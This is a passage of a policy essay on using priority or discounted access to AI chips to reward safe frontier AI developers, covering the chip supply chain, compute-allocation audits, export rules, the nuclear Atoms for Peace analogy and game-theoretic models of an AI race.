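A chip can serve only one company at a time, so giving it to a careful developer also keeps it from a careless one. This solves a problem with a subsidy in the earlier two-company game. Suppose a supplier takes chips worth 1.5 points from a careless company and gives them to its careful rival, but treats the two equally if they behave alike. The careful company's payoff, *b*, then rises from 0 to 1.5, and the careless company's payoff, *c*, falls from 4 to 2.5. If *p* is the chance that the other company is careful, care is worth 3p + 1.5(1 − p), or 1.5p + 1.5, and carelessness is worth 2.5p + (1 − p), or 1.5p + 1. Care is better by half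 a point whatever *p* is, so neither company needs to trust the other. If both become careful, the supplier doesn't need to favor either.

### The supply chain

A few companies dominate each stage of advanced AI chip production. The market shares in the table come from Sastry and colleagues and are a few years old.

| Stage | Main companies | Whom they could favour |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making chips | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced type | Chip factories, but not particular AI developers |
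| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 90% of graphics chips for data centres | Developers and cloud companies that buy its chips |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of the most advanced chips | Chip designers, including Google, which designs its own |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Developers that rent chips |

Nvidia and the cloud companies are best placed to reward a particular developer. Nvidia could deliver its newest chips to careful customers first, and a cloud company could reserve capacity for them or charge them less. TSMC could influence Google by moving it up or down the production queue, but it cannot easily tell which developer will use an Nvidia chip. Governments can intervene at any stage, for instance through export licences or by buying chips themselves.

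The companies that control the supply of compute have poor incentives to run such a scheme alone. Sastry and colleagues note that a cloud company profits from granting access too freely. Google rents chips to developers whose models compete with its own, so it could use safety as an excuse to limit their access.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the independent developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A scheme that covered only rented chips would miss much of Google's and Meta's computing power.

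### How scarce compute is

Developers still spend heavily on compute. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

But chips became easier to get that autumn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* say that some start-ups have been quietly trying to rent out spare servers. Parekh (*AI*, 2026) reports that Anthropic has handed back chips and that Elon Musk's SpaceX has cut the rent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30%. Parekh adds that new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free up more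 for American developers.

The surplus may not last, and it may not include the newest chips or the largest clusters. While it lasts, priority access is worth much less, because developers without it can rent similar chips elsewhere. Suppliers could instead offer a discount, which is valuable even when chips are plentiful, but someone has to pay for it.

### Designing the reward

The scheme should reward developers for meeting a fixed standard that all of them could meet. It could require outside testing before a model is released or used internally, strong protection against theft, prompt incident reports, and a minimum share of compute for safety research. These requirements use up time or chips, and extra compute can partly make up for that.

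Someone then has to check that developers meet the standard. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could demand audit results before letting a developer deploy a model on a large scale. Regulators would write the rules, and the cloud companies would enforce them.

The share of compute that a company uses for safety is hard to check. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026) give a more detailed version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which companies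 would log every job and the chip-hours it used. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check whether half of a company's compute went to customers. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it could hide an entire safety budget as small as Anthropic's.

The threat of losing chips, like the threat of fines, could lead a company to hide its failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbor" rules, which reduce penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. Under such a rule, a developer could keep its place in the queue for chips if it reported a problem and fixed it on time.

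The reward could be earlier delivery, a larger share of the supply or a lower price. Earlier delivery costs the supplier little, since it will sell the chips anyway. A larger share is worth more to the developer but leaves less for other customers. The supplier could also restrict the extra chips to safety research, although the developer might then move its existing chips from safety to other work.

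Developers should have to earn access to chips repeatedly, because a company that receives all its chips at once has less reason to stay careful. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which a government buys most or all of the newest chips at market value and then sells or rents them out. In their illustration, officials review the evidence every six months and may deliver only half of each order, holding the rest for at least another six months. They intended this to slow the whole field, but a reserve could use the same schedule to deliver full orders to careful developers and half orders to others. The government would need a lot of money up front, and the chips would lose value in storage.

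Withdrawing the reward is easiest if the developer rents its chips. A supplier that sells chips can stop future deliveries but cannot easily recover chips it has already delivered. It could in theory build chips that need a licence from a regulator and slow down or stop when the licence expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a related design, which puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can verify or restrict how the chip is used. Nobody has shown that such devices could resist a well-funded attacker, and hackers might learn to switch off the chips. Even a rented data centre is hard to shut down if hospitals and businesses rely on the models it runs, so a threat to delay the next delivery is more believable than a threat to cut off existing customers.

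### What six weeks are worth

Suppose a developer delays its next model by six weeks for safety tests, and its suppliers respond by delivering all its new chips six weeks early. To work out how much time it regains, assume that:

- its compute grows fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute
- the delay sets back all its later models by six weeks too
- it spends all the extra compute on catching up, and its work speeds up in proportion
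- it could not have rented the extra chips elsewhere.

Six weeks of growth at this rate multiplies compute by 4^(6/52), or about 1.17, so the developer has 17% more compute at any moment than it would have had without the privilege. In six weeks it does about seven weeks' work, which regains only one of the six weeks it lost to safety tests. It would need the privilege for about 35 weeks to catch up. If the tests took only two weeks, the same privilege would let it catch up in about 12 weeks.

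Research probably does not speed up in proportion to compute, because people also need time to think of experiments and understand the results. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, 17% more compute makes the work about 8% faster. Making up six lost weeks would then take about 72 weeks.

The reward looks better if the developer uses the extra chips to serve customers. A company of Anthropic's size spends about $770 million a week on compute and infrastructure, so an extra 17% for six weeks would cost it about $800 million. If each extra dollar of compute brought in $1.50 from customers, the company would gain $400 million after paying for the compute. Its revenue is about $1.3 billion a week, so the gain would just cover a delay that cost it 5% of its sales for six weeks, or about $390 million. If the delay cost 10% of sales, the gain would cover half the loss.

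Early delivery can therefore compensate for a short delay, but a developer that fears losing its lead would want early access for much longer than the delay lasts. Both calculations also depend heavily on how scarce chips are. If the developer could have rented the same chips elsewhere at a similar price, the reward would be worth almost nothing.

### "Chips for Peace"

Some proposals would reward countries instead of companies. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests that the United States and its democratic allies offer access to advanced chips to states that regulate frontier AI safely. The plan takes its name and part of its structure from the international control of nuclear technology. Its members would make three commitments:

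- They would hold frontier AI in their own territory to common standards aimed at catastrophic risks.
- Countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, for instance through subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.
- Members would stop outsiders from undercutting the agreement, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could make exclusion from it painful. A central organisation would publish standards, and each member country would write them into its law. Inspectors, other members and national intelligence services would look for violations. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and with it access to frontier hardware and software.

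This would give governments a reason to regulate, but it would affect developers only indirectly. A careless company in a country with good laws could keep buying chips until its own regulator caught it. O'Keefe also worries that governments may go easy on their leading companies, or develop frontier AI themselves and resist inspection. The benefits have to be generous enough to attract members but hard to keep after leaving the agreement, and a departing country could easily keep its chips and model weights. The leading country would also have to follow the rules, but the United States had no federal licensing law for frontier AI in early December 2026.

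Later proposals link chips to safety more explicitly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have an international agency certify each country's regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would instead let manufacturers sell their chips in more countries if they built in tamper-resistant monitoring. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to cooperate, but it relies on the same unproven technology as licences on chips.

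The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed rules for how developers use the compute they already have. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring developers to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would instead cap the share used for research on new capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. These rules would be compulsory, but a supplier could offer extra chips to developers that voluntarily accepted similar limits.

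### Faster recipients and stronger incumbents

Rewarding a company with compute speeds it up, which is a problem if the aim is to slow a race. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute lets a developer run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A developer that passed a safety test in January could use its extra chips to build a much more dangerous system by June.

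*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that, in its model, subsidising compute for a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that is only slightly more concerned often makes everyone less safe. This is a serious problem for a scheme that rewards small improvements in paperwork. The standard for receiving compute has to be demanding, and each new delivery of compute should depend on fresh tests of the developer's latest models.

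Limits on how developers use the extra chips would help too. If developers had to use them to serve customers or do safety research, and auditors also checked how they used their existing chips, most of the reward would be money rather than faster AI development. But some safety research also makes models more capable, so the limits would not fully solve the problem.

The scheme could also favour large companies. A $10 million audit is trivial for a developer that spends $10 billion on compute in a quarter, but it could ruin a start-up. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of compute from such controls. That would spare start-ups the audits, but they would still wait behind the favoured companies for new chips unless suppliers set some aside for them.

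### Who controls the queue

Whoever decides which developers get chips has a lot of power over the industry. Companies would lobby to have the standard for access written around their own practices, and officials could use it to punish critics. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the risk of retaliation is real, since a judge found that the government had used a security designation to punish the company for speaking publicly. A government that controlled the chip supply could have hurt Anthropic more, and might have hidden its motive more easily behind technical reasons.

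An independent body could run the scheme under published criteria, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Sastry and colleagues compare a compute reserve to a central bank, which also controls an important supply and is meant to be free of party politics. Appeals would delay withdrawing chips from a developer that had become dangerous, so the body would also need the power to suspend deliveries briefly while it investigated.

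Competition law is another obstacle, especially if private companies run the scheme. EU law forbids dominant suppliers from putting some customers at a competitive disadvantage by giving them worse terms for equivalent deals. In the United States, rival suppliers that agree to refuse a customer risk breaking the law on boycotts. Nvidia would face less legal risk if it acted alone and applied the same objective test to every customer, and less still if a law required the scheme. Competition authorities have already examined the chip and cloud markets, so suppliers have reason to be cautious.

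### Better algorithms

Chips could also become a weaker reward as training a capable model takes less compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. Kaplan wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years had come from better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

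Both statements can be true because the main training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. In practice an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a company with a million of them could carry out 10^26 operations in about three days. The rest of the time, it can use the chips to serve customers and run experiments, which is also how developers find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that some discoveries require training large models, while others, such as ways to split work between chips, require many chips at once. Anthropic's spending is good evidence that efficient developers still want more compute.

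Algorithmic progress weakens limits on training more than it weakens rewards, because a limit works only if dangerous models need a lot of compute, while a reward works as long as developers want more compute than they have. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another commenter replied that Kaplan had been referring to most Claude models, not all of them, so the strongest ones might have used more compute.

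Compute thresholds will have to fall. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wants regulation of large developers to start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A scheme that used a threshold of 10^26 to decide which developers needed an audit could miss some of the most capable models.

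Sastry and colleagues expect the leading developers to keep competing for chips as long as larger training runs produce better models, even though last year's abilities get cheaper. But early access to chips is a weak incentive for people who build specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's old threshold. A laboratory that built an equally small model for designing pathogens would have little use for thousands of chips.

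## Where access has been tied to conditions

No government, chipmaker or cloud company is publicly known to give a frontier developer extra compute because it behaves safely. The nearest attempt was President Biden's January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. It offered companies federal land for data centres on condition that they protect their model weights and assess the national security implications of models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone had built a data centre under it.

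Governments have granted access to chips in exchange for promises about security, and have given researchers time on public computers. For seventy years they have also shared nuclear technology in exchange for promises not to build nuclear weapons, so there is much more evidence on how that arrangement worked.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It let eighteen close allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the UK, buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, remained almost completely shut out. All other countries could buy a limited amount, and more if they or their companies made security promises.

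The bureau set the limits in total processing performance, a measure on which one Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800.

| Buyer outside the allied countries | Limit on total processing performance | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer making small purchases | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| A whole country, by default | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| A country whose government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
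| One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

By 2027 a single approved company could therefore have had more than six times the default limit for its entire country, and its chips would not have counted towards that limit. To get this status, a company had to meet a long list of conditions set by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Among other things, it had to:

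- guard its data centres to the standard for sensitive US government cloud systems, with an outside assessor confirming this every year
- report twice a year how many advanced chips it had and where they were
- stop relying on advanced chips from China and have no ties to Chinese military users
- prevent the use of its chips for human rights abuses, such as unlawful surveillance
- get permission before training the most powerful closed models outside the United States and the allied countries.

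The bureau could inspect records and buildings. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status and be refused further chips.

None of the conditions required a company to test its models for dangerous capabilities, so a company could have guarded its buildings well and still trained a dangerous model. The bureau did expect the limits themselves to improve safety somewhat. It set them to keep approved companies about 12 months behind the largest clusters, which would leave time to understand each generation of models before the means to build them spread.

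Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments at the time. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), had complained that the rule imposed worldwide licensing on "mainstream computing products". SIA's members sell those products, but the objection was partly fair because the default limits applied even to countries with no record of passing chips to China.

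The withdrawal shows how quickly a change of administration can end such a reward. A company that had begun rebuilding its data centres to gain approved status would have wasted its money.

### Licences for the Gulf states

A case in the United Arab Emirates is better evidence that access to American technology can change a company's conduct. In 2023 American officials worried about links between China and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 then sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began to remove Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement with security conditions that the American and Emirati governments supported. G42 gave up valuable partnerships but gained Microsoft's money and a better chance of getting chips.

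In November 2025 the US approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor whether they did. But the department did not publish the requirements. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, called them a "vague mandate" and urged the government to make them public. Unless the requirements are published, other companies cannot tell what they would have to do to get the same deal, and outsiders cannot check whether G42 and Humain met them.

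Eight months later, in July 2026, the United States began letting the UAE government and approved companies get AI chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the companies include G42 and the local operations of Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The American companies all develop AI models, but the Commerce Department did not choose them for their safety practices.

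Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists the UAE's commitments to protect American technology among the reasons for the upgrade. The Commerce Department also cited the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company, and pointed to reports that chips might reach China. Whatever the motive, a country that can get chips through diplomacy and investment has less reason to earn them through careful conduct. Licence-free access also means that officials no longer have a routine opportunity to check each order.

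### Current rules and smuggling

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) formally repealed the diffusion rule and replaced parts of it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

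The new rule also closes much of a gap in the old controls. Previously, a data centre in Malaysia could rent a Chinese company chips that could not be shipped to China without a licence, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A licence is now required if a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides such companies with more than 12 million in total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, which could perform roughly 10^25 operations in a year of training, or about half the estimate for GPT-4. A Chinese company could still rent from several unlinked data centres, but that would make a large training run harder.

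China can also obtain some chips on conditions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a general presumption against selling it certain chips with a case-by-case review. According to the Federal Register notice, shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Like the conditions for the Gulf, these protect American supply and security but do not require the buyer to develop AI carefully.

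Smuggling weakens any such bargain, because a buyer that can get chips illegally has less need to accept conditions. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, nearly three times the number of H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed a whole country by default. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly, but prosecutions confirm that it happens. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which a network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Some of its members had replaced the Nvidia labels with labels from an invented company.

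Frontier developers in the United States would find smuggling much less useful, because their data centres are hard to hide and need support from the chips' manufacturer. False safety reports would therefore be a bigger problem than a black market for a scheme that rewarded these developers with chips.

### Public computers

Several governments run computers on which researchers and small companies can develop AI. Because the public pays for these computers, a government could easily attach safety conditions to their use. The main programmes instead choose users mostly by the quality and subject of their projects.

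| Programme | Size | How it treats safety |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (United States, since 2024) | Government computers and credits donated by companies | Its first call favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Largest machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips | Supports safety research, among other subjects |
| AI Factories (EU) | Largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | A law on "trustworthy artificial intelligence" created them, but applicants compete mainly on innovation, impact and technical quality |
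| CalCompute (California) | Not yet built; a plan is due by 1 January 2027 | The law calls for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" |

Supporting safety research is different from requiring safe conduct. A university team that studies how to control AI may get computer time because of its subject, even if it handles its own models carelessly. The UK's AI Security Institute offers researchers compute through its Alignment Project, a fund it launched in 2025. The fund makes more safety research possible but does not reward a developer for delaying a dangerous release.

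In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) proposed making access conditional on a review of how projects planned to foresee and prevent harm, with a more demanding review for projects that wanted more compute. They based the level of review on compute because a model's abilities tend to grow with the amount used to train it, while its eventual uses are hard to predict. The final decision would also depend on scientific merit. The proposal is sensible for a public programme because small projects would avoid most of the paperwork, but it was only advice, and the pilot opened without such a system.

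After interviewing more than 20 policymakers and experts, Davies and Vipra (2025) made a similar but less specific recommendation in *Computing Commons*, advising governments to explore conditions on who can use public compute. They mainly wanted to keep the benefits from flowing to the largest technology companies, and they found that most existing programmes serve researchers.

These programmes are too small to influence a frontier developer. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had, on average, fewer than 1.3 million H100s' worth of compute each. For a company with about that much, a year on Isambard-AI would add about a day and a half's worth of its own compute, and a year on JUPITER about a week's worth. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories", with around 100,000 of the newest chips each, would be large enough to interest such a company, so safety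 conditions on them would matter more. But governments would have to decide whether to let a rich company use a computer meant to help its smaller rivals.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that countries should share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The resulting American programme, Atoms for Peace, gave dozens of countries training, research reactors and uranium fuel in return for promises not to use the help for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 to promote nuclear power and check that countries kept such promises.

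The promises attached to early nuclear exports were often weak. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them peacefully but did not have to accept international inspections. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor, and called this a peaceful explosion.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the bargain more precise. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let inspectors check all their nuclear material. In exchange, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the members with nuclear weapons promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions. Since 1992 its members have generally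 required a buyer to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities, not just the equipment it imports.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's records with what they find, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. They aim to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. But for a long time they looked mainly at places the country had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme. The agency then sought broader powers, which many countries have accepted since 1997 in an additional agreement.

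### Fuhrmann's study

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that peaceful nuclear aid had helped to spread nuclear weapons. He assembled data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and tested whether countries with more agreements were more likely to begin a weapons programme or acquire a bomb in a given year. His statistical model took account of other possible causes, such as wealth, industry, military disputes and alliances.

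Fuhrmann found that countries that had received more civil nuclear aid were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to acquire weapons, especially if they faced military threats. This was true even of aid that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or building research reactors. He argues that such aid gives a country trained people and experience, so a weapons programme looks cheaper and more likely to succeed. Threatened governments are more tempted by this opportunity, which governments that feel safe may ignore.

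Fuhrmann also found that from the mid-1950s to 2000, no country began a weapons programme without first receiving civil aid. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between countries that received more aid and those that received less, because almost every country with serious nuclear ambitions received some aid in that period, including many that never tried to build a bomb.

A more serious difficulty is that governments may have asked for civil nuclear aid because they already wanted weapons. Fuhrmann tested for this and still found an effect, but no data can fully reveal a government's secret intentions. In a published exchange in 2010, Christoph Bluth and other critics questioned whether aid was a cause at all, since it does not give a government a motive to build a bomb. But on Fuhrmann's account, aid can have an effect without supplying the motive, as long as some governments are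 undecided and become more willing once the project looks feasible.

The kind of aid probably matters too. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive help, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or plants that can make it. If most of the danger comes from such help, suppliers can withhold it and still share ordinary reactors.

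In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons than other countries. Nuclear power increases technical skill, but it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover. A country that depends on imported reactors and fuel also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller and Fuhrmann may both be right, because Miller studied power programmes and Fuhrmann studied agreements, many of which never led to a power station. A short training course can give a country knowledge without the decades of dependence on foreign supplies that come with a power station.

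South Korea is an example of that dependence. In the mid-1970s it was secretly working towards a nuclear bomb and planned to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The United States had also put its military protection in question, and that threat probably frightened South Korea more.

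Some evidence also suggests that the treaty itself works. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that countries that ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after they tried to account for countries with no interest in weapons joining more readily. So the conditions may reduce the danger even if the technology given in return increases it.

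### What carries over to chips

Fuhrmann's finding is more worrying for chips than for reactors. A research reactor usually helps a weapons programme indirectly, by giving scientists experience, while extra chips speed up AI development directly. Kroenig's solution is also harder to apply to chips. Suppliers can sell a power reactor without the plant that extracts plutonium, but the chips that run a customer service chatbot can also train a frontier model.

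Inspectors learn less from counting chips than from weighing plutonium, because a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, while plutonium has to leave its declared store before it can go into a bomb. Inspectors would therefore need job logs like those that Dean and Larsen propose. Unlike reactors, chips become outdated within a few years, so a buyer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep meeting the suppliers' conditions.

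The treaty's non-nuclear members have also promised not to build nuclear weapons. There is no comparable agreement on which AI systems nobody should build, and frontier developers want chips to build the most capable systems they can. "Chips for Peace" and similar plans would need such an agreement before they could copy the nuclear bargain. In return for American nuclear cooperation, the UAE accepted an unusually clear limit in 2009, when it promised not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The diffusion rule's limit on training the most powerful models abroad was a rough equivalent, but it restricted where companies could train such models and did not require the models to be safe.

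Suppliers have to keep enforcing their conditions even when they want something else from the buyer. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Yet in 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the requirement for full inspections.

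## Rewards and punishments in models of an AI race

Governments usually try only a reward or a punishment on a given problem, so history rarely shows which would have worked better. A mathematical model can compare the two under identical conditions. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) does this for a race between AI teams. In the model, punishing careless teams usually improves safety more, while rewarding careful teams does less damage when the danger is small. But the case for rewards is much weaker if accidents can hurt people outside the race.

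### The race

In one model, two teams compete to be the first to dominate some use of AI. Each round, a team chooses to be safe or unsafe. A safe team pays a cost *c* and advances one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances *s* steps (*s* > 1). The teams also share a benefit *b* each round from the products they already sell, in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together split it. But with probability *p_r*, an unsafe winner suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

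In a typical example, *c* is 1, *b* is 4, *s* is 1.5, *W* is 100 and *B* is 10,000. The table shows a team's average payoff per round, calculated from the formulas with these values and a p_r of 0.6.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

Two safe teams split 10,000 points over 100 rounds, or 50 each per round. A lone unsafe team wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, or about 150 per round, but a disaster wipes this out 60% of the time, so the average is about 60. Small gains from sales make up the rest of the teams' payoffs. As in the earlier game between two companies, each team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

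### How strategies spread

The teams in this model do not work out their best choice. They imitate whoever is doing well. Han and colleagues imagine 100 teams, each of which is always safe or always unsafe. Every so often, one team compares its average payoff with that of another team picked at random, and switches to the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

Here f₁ is the team's own payoff, f₂ is the other team's, and β measures how strongly the difference between them affects the chance of copying. If β is 0.01, a team copies another with the same payoff 50% of the time, and one that earns 100 points more per round 73% of the time. Occasionally a team tries a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can come back.

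In a large population, safety spreads more easily than carelessness if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. In the table, a safe team's two payoffs add up to about 52 and an unsafe team's to 92, so carelessness takes over. When the prize is large and the race is short, safety spreads only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). But the teams would earn more if they were all safe whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/s. At a speed of s = 1.5, these two boundaries divide the values of p_r into three ranges.

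| Value of p_r | What spreads | What earns more if every team does it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Safety | Safety |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Carelessness | Safety |
| Below 0.33 | Carelessness | Carelessness |

On this analysis, only the middle range of risk calls for intervention. That range is wide because self-interest protects the teams only when an unsafe winner is more likely than not to lose everything. It widens with more competitors, since a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others. In *To regulate or not*, which introduced this race model, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) calculated that the range runs from 0.33 to 0.94 with five teams.

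Retaliation does not help much either. In many repeated games, players can protect cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, because a cheat gains in only one round. In this race, one unsafe round gives the unsafe team a lead of half a step. The copier then matches its speed but never catches up, so the unsafe team wins the whole prize and the boundary stays at 0.78. Copying works better in a very long race, where sales matter more than the final prize. With the same costs and benefits, and no chance that users notice unsafe products, copiers in such a race hold out against unsafe teams once p_r exceeds 0.25.

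### Slowing down the unsafe

To study punishment, Han and colleagues add teams that always act safely and slow down any rival that has acted unsafely. A real company might do this by reporting a rival to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. Punishing a rival also reduces the punisher's own speed.

Suppose the punisher and its target lose the same amount of speed. If each loses 0.75 steps a round, the punisher crawls along at 0.25 and the unsafe team at 0.75. The unsafe team still wins, but it takes about twice as long, so its prize is worth half as much per round. Punishers then spread at the expense of unsafe teams if p_r is above 0.67, instead of 0.78. In general, they do so if

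p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where *r* is the number of rounds the race lasts after the slowdown. (The published formula has 2Wr, but the step before it gives 2W/r.) If each team loses 1.5 steps, neither can ever finish, and punishment works all the way down to 0.33. Punishment can therefore help even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target.

Punishing unsafe teams works only as long as someone keeps doing it. While everyone is safe, teams that never punish earn as much as punishers and can gradually replace them. Unsafe teams then return because nobody is left to slow them down.

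Punishment is more powerful when it slows the punisher less, but it can then go too far. If a punisher gives up 0.3 steps a round to slow its rival by 1, it moves at 0.7 and the unsafe team at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. It would win even if p_r were zero. When p_r is 0.1, two unsafe teams would earn about 69 points a round each, but the punishers take over and earn 51. Han and colleagues call it over-regulation when punishment suppresses fast development that would have been worth its risk to the teams.

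### Speeding up the safe

A rewarding team is also always safe, but it gives up some speed to make a safe rival faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. If the giver loses s_α steps a round and the recipient gains s_β, rewarders spread at the expense of unsafe teams if

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

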